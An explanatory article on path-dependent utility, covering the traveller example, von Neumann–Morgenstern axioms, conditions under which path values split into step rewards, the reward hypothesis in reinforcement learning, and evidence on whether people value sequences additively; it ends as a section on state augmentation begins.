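# Utility that depends on the path: how agents value and evaluate sequences of states

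## What does it mean for utility to depend on the path?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses or ought to choose among options whose results it often cannot foresee. The theory represents the agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most introductions treat an outcome as how things end, such as a prize, a diagnosis or the final position of a game. An agent has path-dependent utility if it also cares how that end came about. Such an agent can value two sequences of events differently even if they start and end the same way.

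Many everyday aims have this form. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) examined planning programs, which search for a series of actions leading to a goal. Of the 67 papers they classified from three planning conferences of the 1990s, 55 judged a plan only by whether the goal held when the plan finished. That test leaves out deadlines, maintenance goals (keeping something true throughout a period) and prevention goals (reaching one condition without letting another arise on the way). Someone who must keep a store room cold from noon to midnight has failed if it warms up at six, even if it is cold again by midnight.

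In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who prefers some ways of winning to others, perhaps because one surprised her opponent. He proposes to count the final stage together with its history as the outcome. The utility of that sequence then measures how the agent ranks it against other sequences, and it need not break down into amounts for the separate stages.

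### The traveller

The following example adapts a case by the researcher John Wentworth. A traveller starts in either Washington or Philadelphia. Trains from both cities run to the same junction, where other trains leave for New York and Boston. The traveller wants to go on to New York if they started in Washington, and to Boston if they started in Philadelphia.

| Path | Utility |
|---|---|
| Washington – junction – New York | 10 |
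| Washington – junction – Boston | 0 |
| Philadelphia – junction – Boston | 10 |
| Philadelphia – junction – New York | 0 |

Suppose that a utility *u* that depends only on the final city could reproduce these preferences. It would need *u*(New York) > *u*(Boston) to match the preference between the two journeys from Washington, and *u*(Boston) > *u*(New York) to match the preference between the two from Philadelphia. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, so choosing values other than 10 and 0 would not help.

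Each of the four paths has a different pair of first and last cities, so a function of start and finish together would fit the table. Adding an earlier state, the traveller's home, from which the traveller leaves for either Washington or Philadelphia, rules this out. The paths home – Washington – junction – New York and home – Philadelphia – junction – New York have the same start and end, but their utilities still differ by 10. Utility is path-dependent in the strict sense if it can differ between two paths with the same start and the same end. The shorter version without the home is enough for most purposes, because the traveller has already left the city of departure when choosing at the junction.

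### States, paths, policies and lotteries

A state is a description of everything the model includes about the situation at one time. In the traveller's model, a state includes only the traveller's location; a richer model might add the hour or the money left. In decision theory, "state" can also mean a fact outside the agent's control that influences what an act leads to, such as whether it rains (Briggs, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

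A path is a sequence of states, with the actions taken between them. Other authors call it a "history" or "trajectory". Haddawy and Hanks call it a "chronicle" and treat it as equivalent to the decision theorist's "outcome". *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines a path as a chain of transitions, each beginning where the previous one ended. A transition is a triple of a state, an action and the state that follows. The traveller's preferences don't depend on the actions, so listing the places is enough.

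A policy is a rule for choosing what to do at each point. Some policies take only the present state as input, such as "at the junction, board the New York train". Others take the whole path so far, such as "at the junction, board the New York train if the journey began in Washington, and otherwise the Boston train". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh let a policy depend on the whole past. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) consider only policies that depend on the present state, since common learning algorithms work with those. Both definitions allow a policy to choose at random, with stated probabilities.

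Even a policy without randomness seldom determines which path will occur, because the world can respond unpredictably. For example, a train might break down or be diverted. Together, the policy and the way the world responds determine a probability for each path. A probability distribution over outcomes is called a lottery, so choosing between policies is choosing between lotteries over paths.

The probabilities in the formula can be subjective or objective. A subjective probability is an agent's degree of belief, such as its confidence that the train will run to New York. An objective chance is a feature of the world, such as the chance that a fair die lands on six. Briggs notes that expected utility theorists often interpret probabilities as degrees of belief, though the formulas don't require this, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem appears below, used objective chances.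 An agent that plans by its own estimates uses subjective probabilities in the same formula.

### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Briggs gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, which averages to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities 5, 0 and 10 were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would average 4.4, more than the 4 for taking it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

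For paths the formula is the same, and Haddawy and Hanks state it for their chronicles:

EU(plan) = Σ P(path | plan) × U(path),

where the sum runs over all possible paths and P(path | plan) is the probability of a path if the agent follows the plan. A traveller who leaves Washington on a train that has, by the traveller's own estimate, an 80 per cent chance of reaching New York and a 20 per cent chance of ending up in Boston has a plan worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

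In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that explains why an agent should average in this way and where the numbers come from. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and a third lottery to the same mixture with B in place of A.

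Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain independence with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets the third lottery regardless of its choice. If it lands tails, the agent gets whichever of A or B it chose. The choice matters only on tails, where the agent prefers A.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and gives each lottery a utility equal to its expected utility. This function is unique, except that multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any preference. In the traveller's table, 1 and 0 would work as well as 10 and 0.

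The proof also shows how to find the numbers. We assign 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, we find the mixture of best and worst that the agent considers equally good. Suppose the traveller could also stay the night at the junction after leaving Washington, and considers that as good as a 30 per cent chance of one of the good journeys and a 70 per cent chance of one of the bad ones. That path then has utility 3. Utility in this sense represents preference rather than pleasure or money, though an agent may prefer an outcome because it brings either.

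The axioms don't restrict what an outcome can be. It can be a sum of money, the final position of a chess game, or the whole game move by move. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the theorem to finite paths without any further assumption about the agent. In their example, which has the same structure as the traveller's, an agent takes one of two routes to a common state and then chooses between two final states. The axioms allow its preference between the final states to reverse depending on the route it took. The traveller is therefore rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard.

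Under the four axioms alone, every path is a separate item, and its utility need not be related to the utility of a path that differs from it in a single step, so a designer would have to specify one number per path. The best policy may also have to depend on the agent's whole past.

Completeness is also a stronger assumption than it may seem when the outcomes are paths. The traveller must be able to compare Washington – New York with Philadelphia – Boston, which are equally good according to the table, although nobody at the junction can still choose between them. The comparison can guide a real choice for a traveller still at home, but it is hypothetical for one already under way. Someone who doubts that an agent has preferences between options it can never face therefore has a reason to doubt that completeness holds in the second case.

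### What "higher-order" and "network of states" mean

Here, "higher-order utility function" means a utility function whose argument is a sequence or network of states rather than a single state. The term is not standard in decision theory, and published work uses other names for related ideas. Subramani and colleagues speak of functions from trajectories to real numbers. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2025), in *History-dependent Preferences*, study agents whose preferences depend on how often they have chosen each alternative before.

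The label makes most sense as a matter of degree:

- A utility of one state, *u*(*s*), gives New York the same value whatever came before.
- A utility of a transition, *u*(*s*, *s*′), can value arriving in New York from the junction differently from arriving there by sea. With the action included, this is the form of the usual reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Adding up such rewards along the path is a further assumption.
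- A utility of a window takes the last *k* states together.
- A utility of the whole path, *U*(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), takes everything from start to finish.

Each form includes the simpler ones as special cases, since a function of many states can ignore all but the last. The traveller needs a window of three states because both journeys to New York end with the junction and then New York, and differ only in the state before those. If the line ran through a second junction before the choice, the window would have to hold four. The number of values to specify can grow quickly with the length of the window. A model with five states has at most 5 values for single states, 25 for pairs and 125 for windows of three. Subramani and colleagues consider arbitrary functions of whole trajectories, the most general form, a good way to capture intuitive kinds of objective but generally intractable to optimise.

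A utility can depend on the entire past without using every detail of it. The agents in the work of Dolgopolov and colleagues respond to how often they made each choice in the past, so two pasts with the same choices in a different order count as the same.

Two other uses of "higher-order" are easy to confuse with this one. June Ku's "higher-order utility functions", in *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, apply to decisions about what to value or how to decide, so they are preferences about one's own preferences. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) takes the word from mathematics, where a higher-order function takes another function as its input. It models a goal as a function of the entire process that leads from actions to outcomes.

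"Network of states" is also ambiguous, because it can describe two different diagrams. One is a graph of the states an agent can be in. Each state appears once, an arrow joins two states if the agent can move from one to the other, and a path is a route along the arrows. The traveller's graph has five states (two departure cities, the junction and two destinations) and four arrows.

The other drawing is the branching tree of what could happen. It starts from one state and splits wherever a choice or a chance event could go more than one way, and its branches never rejoin. For a traveller who starts at home, the tree contains the junction twice, once after Washington and once after Philadelphia, and New York and Boston twice each. Exactly one path leads to each point of the tree. Writing a utility at the tip of every branch is therefore the same thing as giving a utility to every complete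 path. (A still more demanding agent could value the tree as a whole, including branches it never takes.)

The graph is usually far smaller than the tree. If there are ten stages in a row, each offering two roads that meet again before the next stage, the graph has 31 states (the start and three more for each stage) but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete paths. A utility of final states needs one number here, because all the paths end in the same place, while an unrestricted utility of paths needs 1,024.

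Essays on rationality often use another kind of diagram, in which the arrows show what an agent prefers, not where it can go. The online essay *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that in such a diagram only the states can be better or worse. The diagram can't represent a preference for one trajectory over another unless someone defines a new, larger set of states. For the traveller, "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" would become two states, and a utility function over final states could again represent the traveller's preferences. Utility would still depend on the past, but the past would now be part of the state's description.

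### Cases that resemble path dependence

People often care about a route only for its effects. A driver might take the coast road to Boston because it uses less fuel and she wants to arrive with some left. If the description of the final state includes the fuel gauge, a utility function over final states can represent her preferences. An agent's utility depends on the path if the agent still considers one route better when both lead to exactly the same final state, including the fuel left and the agent's mood and memories. The traveller in the example would still consider one route better, but the driver would not.

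Wants can also change on the way. Suppose a passenger leaves Washington wanting to go to New York, talks to a Bostonian, and reaches the junction wanting to go to Boston. At each moment this passenger may care only about the final city, but their utility function has changed. The traveller has a single utility function throughout, and it covers all four journeys before any of them begins. The two can behave alike at the junction, since both may take a train that other passengers from the same city would refuse. We can tell them apart by asking before departure, when the traveller can already say which city should follow Washington and which should follow Philadelphia, while the passenger would name New York in either case. Schwarz holds that a choice at the first stage should be based on the preferences the agent has at that stage.

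Missing preferences are harder to recognise from an agent's behaviour. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth recalls his earlier example of an agent that won't trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. What it eats depends on which pizza it had first, so its utility seems to depend on the path. But the agent may simply have no preference between the two and keep whatever it has. In that case its preferences violate completeness, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them, whether over pizzas or over paths. Wentworth once thought such gaps harmless but has since withdrawn the claim. The traveller, by contrast, has a preference in each case. Coming from Washington with a ticket to Boston, the traveller would pay to exchange it for one to New York, and coming from Philadelphia would pay for the opposite exchange.

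## When can the value of a path be split into rewards for its steps?

The traveller has only four journeys to rank, so listing a utility for each is easy. In the example of ten stages with two roads each, the list would need 1,024 numbers. Additive utility would be more convenient: each step gets a reward, and the utility of a path is the sum of its rewards. Whether this works depends on the agent's preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, add successively stronger conditions, and prove what form the utility function must take under each.

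In the table, *t* is a step from one state to the next, τ is the rest of the path, and *t*·τ is the step followed by the rest. The last column shows how many numbers a designer would have to supply for the ten-stage example, which has 40 possible steps and 31 states.

| Condition on preferences | Utility of a path | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | a separate number for each path | 1,024 |
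| Memorylessness | u(*t*·τ) = r(*t*) + m(*t*)u(τ) | 80 |
| Additivity | u(*t*·τ) = r(*t*) + u(τ) | 40 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 31 |

Each condition implies the ones above it.

### Memorylessness: a reward and a multiplier

Preferences are memoryless if the agent ranks the continuations from a state, and lotteries over those continuations, in the same way whatever path led there. Suppose someone who reaches the junction well rested prefers New York to Boston, and Boston to a coin toss between New York and going nowhere. If her preferences are memoryless, she has both preferences after a terrible journey too.

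Under this condition, every step has two numbers, a reward r(*t*) and a positive multiplier m(*t*), and the empty path has utility 0. If a step has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the continuation is worth 10, the whole path is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Adding a step with reward 1 and multiplier 2 before that path gives 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. The multiplier represents how much the step changes the importance of everything after it. For example, a passenger who sleeps badly on a night train may care less about the whole next day but still rank the ways of spending it in the same order.

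The proof uses the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. For any step *t*, the agent ranks the lotteries over what can follow *t*, and it also ranks the same lotteries with *t* added in front. Memorylessness makes the two rankings identical, so u(L) and u(*t*·L) are two utility functions for the same preferences. By the theorem, they can differ only by a positive factor m(*t*) and an added constant r(*t*), so u(*t*·L) = m(*t*)u(L) + r(*t*).

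The original axiom doesn't allow a multiplier of 0, because it would erase every difference between continuations. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes an exception for terminal events, after which nothing that happens matters to the agent.

Memoryless preferences also simplify the agent's choices. If every policy has a well-defined value, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, then there is a best policy that depends only on the present state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

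### Additivity: the multiplier becomes 1

Memorylessness does not guarantee that the value of a path is a plain sum of rewards. A second traveller prefers New York to Boston wherever the journey began. From the junction, New York is worth 10 and Boston 4. The train from Washington has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the train from Philadelphia has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The journey to New York is therefore worth 7 from Washington and 10 from Philadelphia, while the journey to Boston is worth 4 from either city. New York is worth 3 more than Boston when the journey starts in Washington, and 6 more when it starts in Philadelphia. If the values were sums of rewards, these two differences would be equal, because the reward for the first leg cancels out when we compare two journeys that share it.

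The additivity axiom applies when two gambles offer, with the same probability, a journey with the same beginning. If we replace that beginning with another one in both gambles, the agent must still prefer the same gamble.

The second traveller breaks this rule. Let gamble A be an even chance of going on to New York or getting an unrelated path worth 0. Let gamble B be an even chance of going on to Boston or getting an unrelated path worth 4. If the journey begins in Washington, A is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 and B is worth (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If it begins in Philadelphia, A is worth 5 and B is still worth 4. The traveller therefore prefers B when starting from Washington and A when starting from Philadelphia, despite ranking New York above Boston in both cases.

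Additivity forces every multiplier m to be 1. Take a continuation τ with a utility other than 0. An even chance of τ or stopping is as good as an even chance of stopping or τ. Additivity lets us attach a step *t* to τ in the first gamble and to stopping in the second, so the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of *t*·τ or stopping and an even chance of *t* alone or τ alone. If r(*t*) = 2 and u(τ) = 10, the first gamble is worth (2 + 10m)/2 and the second (2 + 10)/2, so m = 1.

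Additivity lets the agent optimise the open parts of a path separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. It also helps address the worry that the traveller must compare journeys from different cities, even though nobody at the junction can choose between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that an additive agent's preferences among lotteries from one starting state determine its preferences among all paths that it can reach from there. The choices of someone still at home would therefore determine the comparisons that choices at the junction cannot.

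Additive utility can still be path-dependent in the strict sense. If the line through Washington has a fine view and gives a reward of 5, while the line through Philadelphia gives 2, trips from home to the junction on the two lines differ in utility by 3, even though they start and end in the same places. Additivity does rule out interaction, where the value of one step depends on another.

### Path-obliviousness: only the difference in potential

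The strongest condition is path-obliviousness. Under it, we can replace the journeys in a pair of gambles with others that take different routes, and even start elsewhere, without changing the preference between the gambles, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. Two paths with the same start and the same end are therefore equally good, whatever states they pass through.

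Every state then has a potential φ, and a path is worth the potential of its last state minus that of its first. If φ is 1 for Washington, 3 for the junction and 8 for New York, the two legs are worth 2 and 5, and the journey is worth 7. A round trip is worth 0. To construct φ, we pick a state from which the agent can reach all the others and give it any potential. The potential of each other state is that number plus the utility of a path to it. Any path will do, because all paths between the same two states are equally good.

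Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as examples of activities in which only the result matters, and gymnastics, figure skating and diving as examples in which the whole performance matters. Which group an activity belongs to can depend on the player. Schwarz's chess player is pleased to have surprised her opponent, so the whole game matters to her.

### Why no step rewards fit the traveller

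For the original traveller, we can try to give the four legs rewards *w* (from Washington), *p* (from Philadelphia), *n* (to New York) and *b* (to Boston). The two good journeys would be worth *w* + *n* and *p* + *b*, and in the table, their values total 20. The two bad journeys would be worth *w* + *b* and *p* + *n*, and their values total 0. But both totals would have to equal *w* + *p* + *n* + *b*, so no such rewards exist. Changing the scale doesn't help. If we triple every utility and add 5, the totals become 70 and 10, which still differ.

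A potential difference is a special kind of sum, so the argument also rules out potentials, even in the short version of the example, where the first and last cities together determine the utility.

Rewards with multipliers cannot represent the traveller's preferences either. The traveller's ranking of New York and Boston at the junction reverses when the city of departure changes. With positive multipliers, the continuation to New York would therefore have to be worth both more and less than the continuation to Boston. The preferences are not memoryless, so only the first of the four forms in the table fits them.

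Any path utility can be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that came before. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define the reward for a step *t* after a history *h* as u(*h*·*t*) − u(*h*), the amount by which the step raises the utility of the path so far. If unfinished journeys are worth 0, the leg to New York earns 10 after Washington and 0 after Philadelphia. The rewards along a path then add up to its utility. But computing them may require the entire history, although the traveller in this example needs to remember only the city of departure.

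### The reward hypothesis

These questions matter in reinforcement learning because its standard model assumes that each step has a reward. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, each step yields a reward, and the agent maximises the expected total. The agent often discounts later rewards by a fixed factor γ below 1 per step, mainly to keep the total finite when the path is endless. In the formula above, this means giving every step the same multiplier γ.

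Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. The traveller seems to be a counterexample, unless what the traveller wants doesn't count as a goal.

The model with a fixed discount can fail to represent even memoryless preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, starting down immediately and continuing straight to the low path is worth 70, and doing so after one more step is worth 60.

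No fixed discount γ produces these numbers, although nothing about them looks irrational. One more step on the middle path lowers a prospect's value from 80 to 70, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ. One more step on the high path lowers a prospect's value from 70 to 60, so that step's reward must be 60 − 70γ. The middle step's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. An agent that stays on the middle path forever would therefore do better than one that stays on the high path, but the middle path is supposed to have utility 0 and the high path 50. With γ = 0.9, the model gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path.

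Giving each step its own multiplier solves the problem. Pitis gives the middle step a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875, and the high step a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5. The middle step followed by a path worth 80 is then worth 0.875 × 80 = 70, the high step followed by that whole sequence is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the high path is worth 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, as required.

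Pitis derived the same reward-and-multiplier form as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh three years earlier, from different assumptions. His agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, whereas theirs ranks paths, and he assumes that its preferences don't depend on history. To the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms he adds dynamic consistency, indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour, and a condition that makes the distant future's effect on value shrink toward zero. Individual multipliers may exceed 1 as long as this condition holds.

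He also proves that if preferences of this kind have a best policy that depends only on the present state, then for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function makes that policy best and gives it the right value. The cliff walker can therefore learn from ordinary rewards to go down to the low path. The errors affect the ranking of worse policies, so they matter for an agent that never finds the best one.

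Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis holds under certain conditions. They add one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the usual four. It requires that putting a step *t* in front of two continuations multiplies the difference between their values by γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. In the earlier example, a step with reward 2 and multiplier 0.5 turned a continuation worth 10 into a path worth 7. The same step turns a continuation worth 4 into a path worth 4, so the difference falls from 6 to 3.

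The axiom expresses this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. One lottery gives a two-thirds chance of the step followed by the better continuation, and a one-third chance of the worse continuation alone. The other swaps the two continuations. In the example, both lotteries are worth 6, since (2 × 7 + 4)/3 = (2 × 4 + 10)/3 = 6.

The five axioms hold if and only if some reward per step, discounted by γ(*t*), represents the agent's preferences. If γ(*t*) is always 1, the new axiom is equivalent to additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ(*t*) may also exceed 1, the new axiom corresponds to memorylessness. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as axiomatically settled. This is accurate if we take the result as separating goals that satisfy all five axioms, which step rewards can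 represent, from goals that they can't represent, such as the traveller's.

### Tasks that no reward singles out

A designer may have in mind only a list of acceptable behaviours, not preferences over paths. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present step. They considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of paths. For each, they proved that some pairs of task and environment have no suitable reward function.

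One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then each action is part of an optimal policy in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal too. When rewards add up, the calculation is the same as for the traveller, and the two acceptable combinations together have the same total as the two unacceptable ones.

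The agent needs no memory for this task, since the policy "the first action here, the second one there" works. A designer could also teach that policy alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action a chosen policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But no reward of this type can express that either of the two policies is acceptable and the others are not.

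Another example from Abel and colleagues is less convincing. In this task, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues reply that such policies lead to identical histories, so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. Bowling and colleagues do accept the task with opposite actions as a real limit, and trace it to a violation of temporal γ-indifference.

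A designer can find out in advance whether a task is expressible. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal value, and a higher value than the policies that differ from them. This is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The algorithm either returns a reward function or reports that none exists. The answer depends on the environment, and a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

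The researchers also ran the test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. These results suggest that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, though results from small random environments may not tell us much about the tasks that designers set.

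### Combining goals, and goals with strict priorities

Some agents leave the reward model because they have more than one goal. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a person who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding the two kinds of value gives:

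| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

Each goal taken alone is memoryless, but the sum is not. Judged from the start, the best plan is to play for one day and then work, which is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working straight away and 3.18 for playing two days first. So before playing, the person prefers a day of play followed by work to working from now on, but after one day of play they prefer the reverse. Pitis proves that if goals may discount the future at different rates, no way of combining them can always produce preferences that satisfy the four axioms, are dynamically consistent and rank options equally whenever they are equally good by every goal. His remedy is a reward that depends on more than the original state, so that it can take past play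 into account.

Some designers want safety to outweigh any amount of reward, however small the risk. This strict priority violates continuity. If one safe plan is better than another, adding any chance of disaster to the better plan makes it worse than the other, so no probability of disaster makes the two equally good.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms still has utilities, if each utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares entry by entry, starting with the first. Suppose the first entry is minus the probability of disaster and the second is expected reward. The agent then prefers a plan with no risk and a reward of 1, whose utility is (0, 1), to a plan with a 10 per cent risk and a reward of 100, whose utility is (−0.1, 100). In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues extended Hausner's result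 to paths. If memorylessness also holds, the formula for a step is the same as before, except that the reward becomes a list and the multiplier a matrix. Through this matrix, future safety can affect the lower-priority entries, but reward can never affect safety.

Lists of rewards can also express some tasks that single rewards can't. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the pair that choose opposite actions. Bowling and colleagues note that this requires violating at least one of the axioms.

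Some recent work does not require the value of a path to split into step rewards. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person scores each trajectory as a whole. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a step-by-step structure, but the agent tracks a quantity that each step updates, and the paper's axioms apply to that quantity together with the plan.

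### Schwarz against adding up stages

The theorems begin with preferences over paths and derive rewards from them. Designers often do the reverse, rating each stage and then adding up the ratings. Schwarz argues in *Aggregating utility across time* that this gives strange results when a choice affects the number of stages.

He compares a short life with a single stage worth 10 and a long life with eleven stages worth 1 each. The long life wins by 11 to 10. But utility functions usually have no natural zero, so subtracting 2 from every stage should not change which life is better. After the subtraction, the long life totals −11 and the short one 8, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

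Adding a constant to the utility of every path changes no preference, but adding a constant to the reward for every step does, because longer paths receive it more often. The theorem about additive preferences fixes the zero by giving the empty path a utility of 0. A step then has a reward of 0 exactly when the agent is indifferent between taking it and stopping, so subtracting 2 from every step's reward describes an agent with different preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the general point in terms borrowed from linguistics. A reward of 7 is syntax, and it gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents.

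This does not answer Schwarz's more important objection. If the agent considers a barely tolerable stage even slightly better than none, the stage has a positive reward, and enough such stages will outweigh any short and happy life. Schwarz finds it perfectly rational to prefer the short life. If an agent prefers it however long the alternative lasts, its preferences are not additive, but they may still be memoryless. For example, if each tolerable stage has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.8, their total value never exceeds 5, however many there are. The drawback is that a happy stage at the end of a long life then counts for very little.

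Averaging avoids the dependence on the zero point but has other odd consequences. It ranks a long life at −10 throughout above a short one at −11. It can also favor a miserable ending over an acceptable one. Adding one miserable stage at −5 to a happy life of six stages at 10 gives an average of about 7.9, while adding three acceptable stages at 3 gives about 7.7. Schwarz grants that someone might have such preferences but denies that rationality requires them. He therefore assigns utility to the whole sequence, and he recommends that utilitarians likewise treat entire lives, not momentary stages, as the bearers of moral value.

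### Do people add up the parts?

Psychologists can also test whether additivity describes human behaviour. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the discounted additive model "has little empirical support".

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec collected some of the clearest evidence in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993). They asked students to imagine free dinners. Of those who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when they had to choose the order of two dinners, one French and one Greek, in one month and in two, 57 per cent put the French dinner last. At least 37 per cent must have given both answers. No additive utility with a fixed weight for each date fits these people, because wanting the French dinner sooner means that the earlier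 date has more weight, so the better dinner should come first.

In another question, people chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends. A large majority chose the second if they were going to eat at home on the third, but a small majority chose the first if they were going to have a lobster dinner on the third. The third weekend was the same in both options, so with additive utility it could not have affected the choice. Loewenstein and Prelec explained the answers by suggesting that people like a sequence to improve over time and like its good events to be spread out.

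In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues put 32 participants through two painful trials. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature slowly rose to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, 22 picked the long one. If the disvalue of pain adds up over time, this choice is a mistake, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds of milder pain.

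The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that people may be right not to value a life by adding up the well-being in its moments. He imagined one life that rises from a deprived childhood to a contented old age, and another that begins well and declines. Even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, most of us think the rising life is better. Velleman denied that this is simply because later years count for more. He compared someone whose troubled marriage ends in divorce, followed by a happy second marriage, with someone whose troubled marriage grows into a happy one. The happy years may be equally good and come at the same age, but in the second case the earlier struggle contributed to them. Velleman held that this changes what the struggle was worth to the person's life, which is a kind of interaction between stages that additivity rules out.

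A defender of additivity can reply that such judgments reflect errors of memory rather than values. This reply works well for the cold-water experiment. Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by how people remember pain. Their memories depend heavily on the worst and last moments and hardly at all on duration. Participants who relied on their memories could easily have chosen more pain without valuing it.

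Distorted memory is a weaker explanation for the dinners, which lay in the future. The defender might say instead that people enjoy looking forward to a good dinner, and that this enjoyment adds a reward to the days before it. That could preserve additivity, but only by including the agent's expectations in the description of each state. Velleman's lives present a different problem, because readers have both lives laid out in full and don't need to remember anything. Some readers may fail to hold the totals equal, and imagine the happy old age as happier for being hard-won. But a reader who does hold the totals equal and still prefers the rising life has not obviously made a mistake.

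Pitis points out, as do Bowling and colleagues, that people are often irrational, so their behaviour can't refute a theory of rational goals. This is a fair defence of the four basic axioms. It works less well for memorylessness and additivity, because an agent can violate them while satisfying all four axioms, as the traveller does.

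## How much of the past must the agent remember?

An agent with memoryless preferences can choose well by looking only at its present state. The traveller also needs to remember which city they visited earlier, because the right train at the junction depends on it. The usual remedy is to add to the present state whatever facts about the past still matter to the agent's preferences. This is called state augmentation, and the result is an augmented state.

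### Splitting the junction

To build augmented states, we look for a state where the agent ranks the continuations differently depending on which of two paths it took to get there. We split that state in two, one for each kind of past. Some other fact about the past may still matter, so we check the new states in the same way. We can stop when the ranking within each new state no longer depends on the past.

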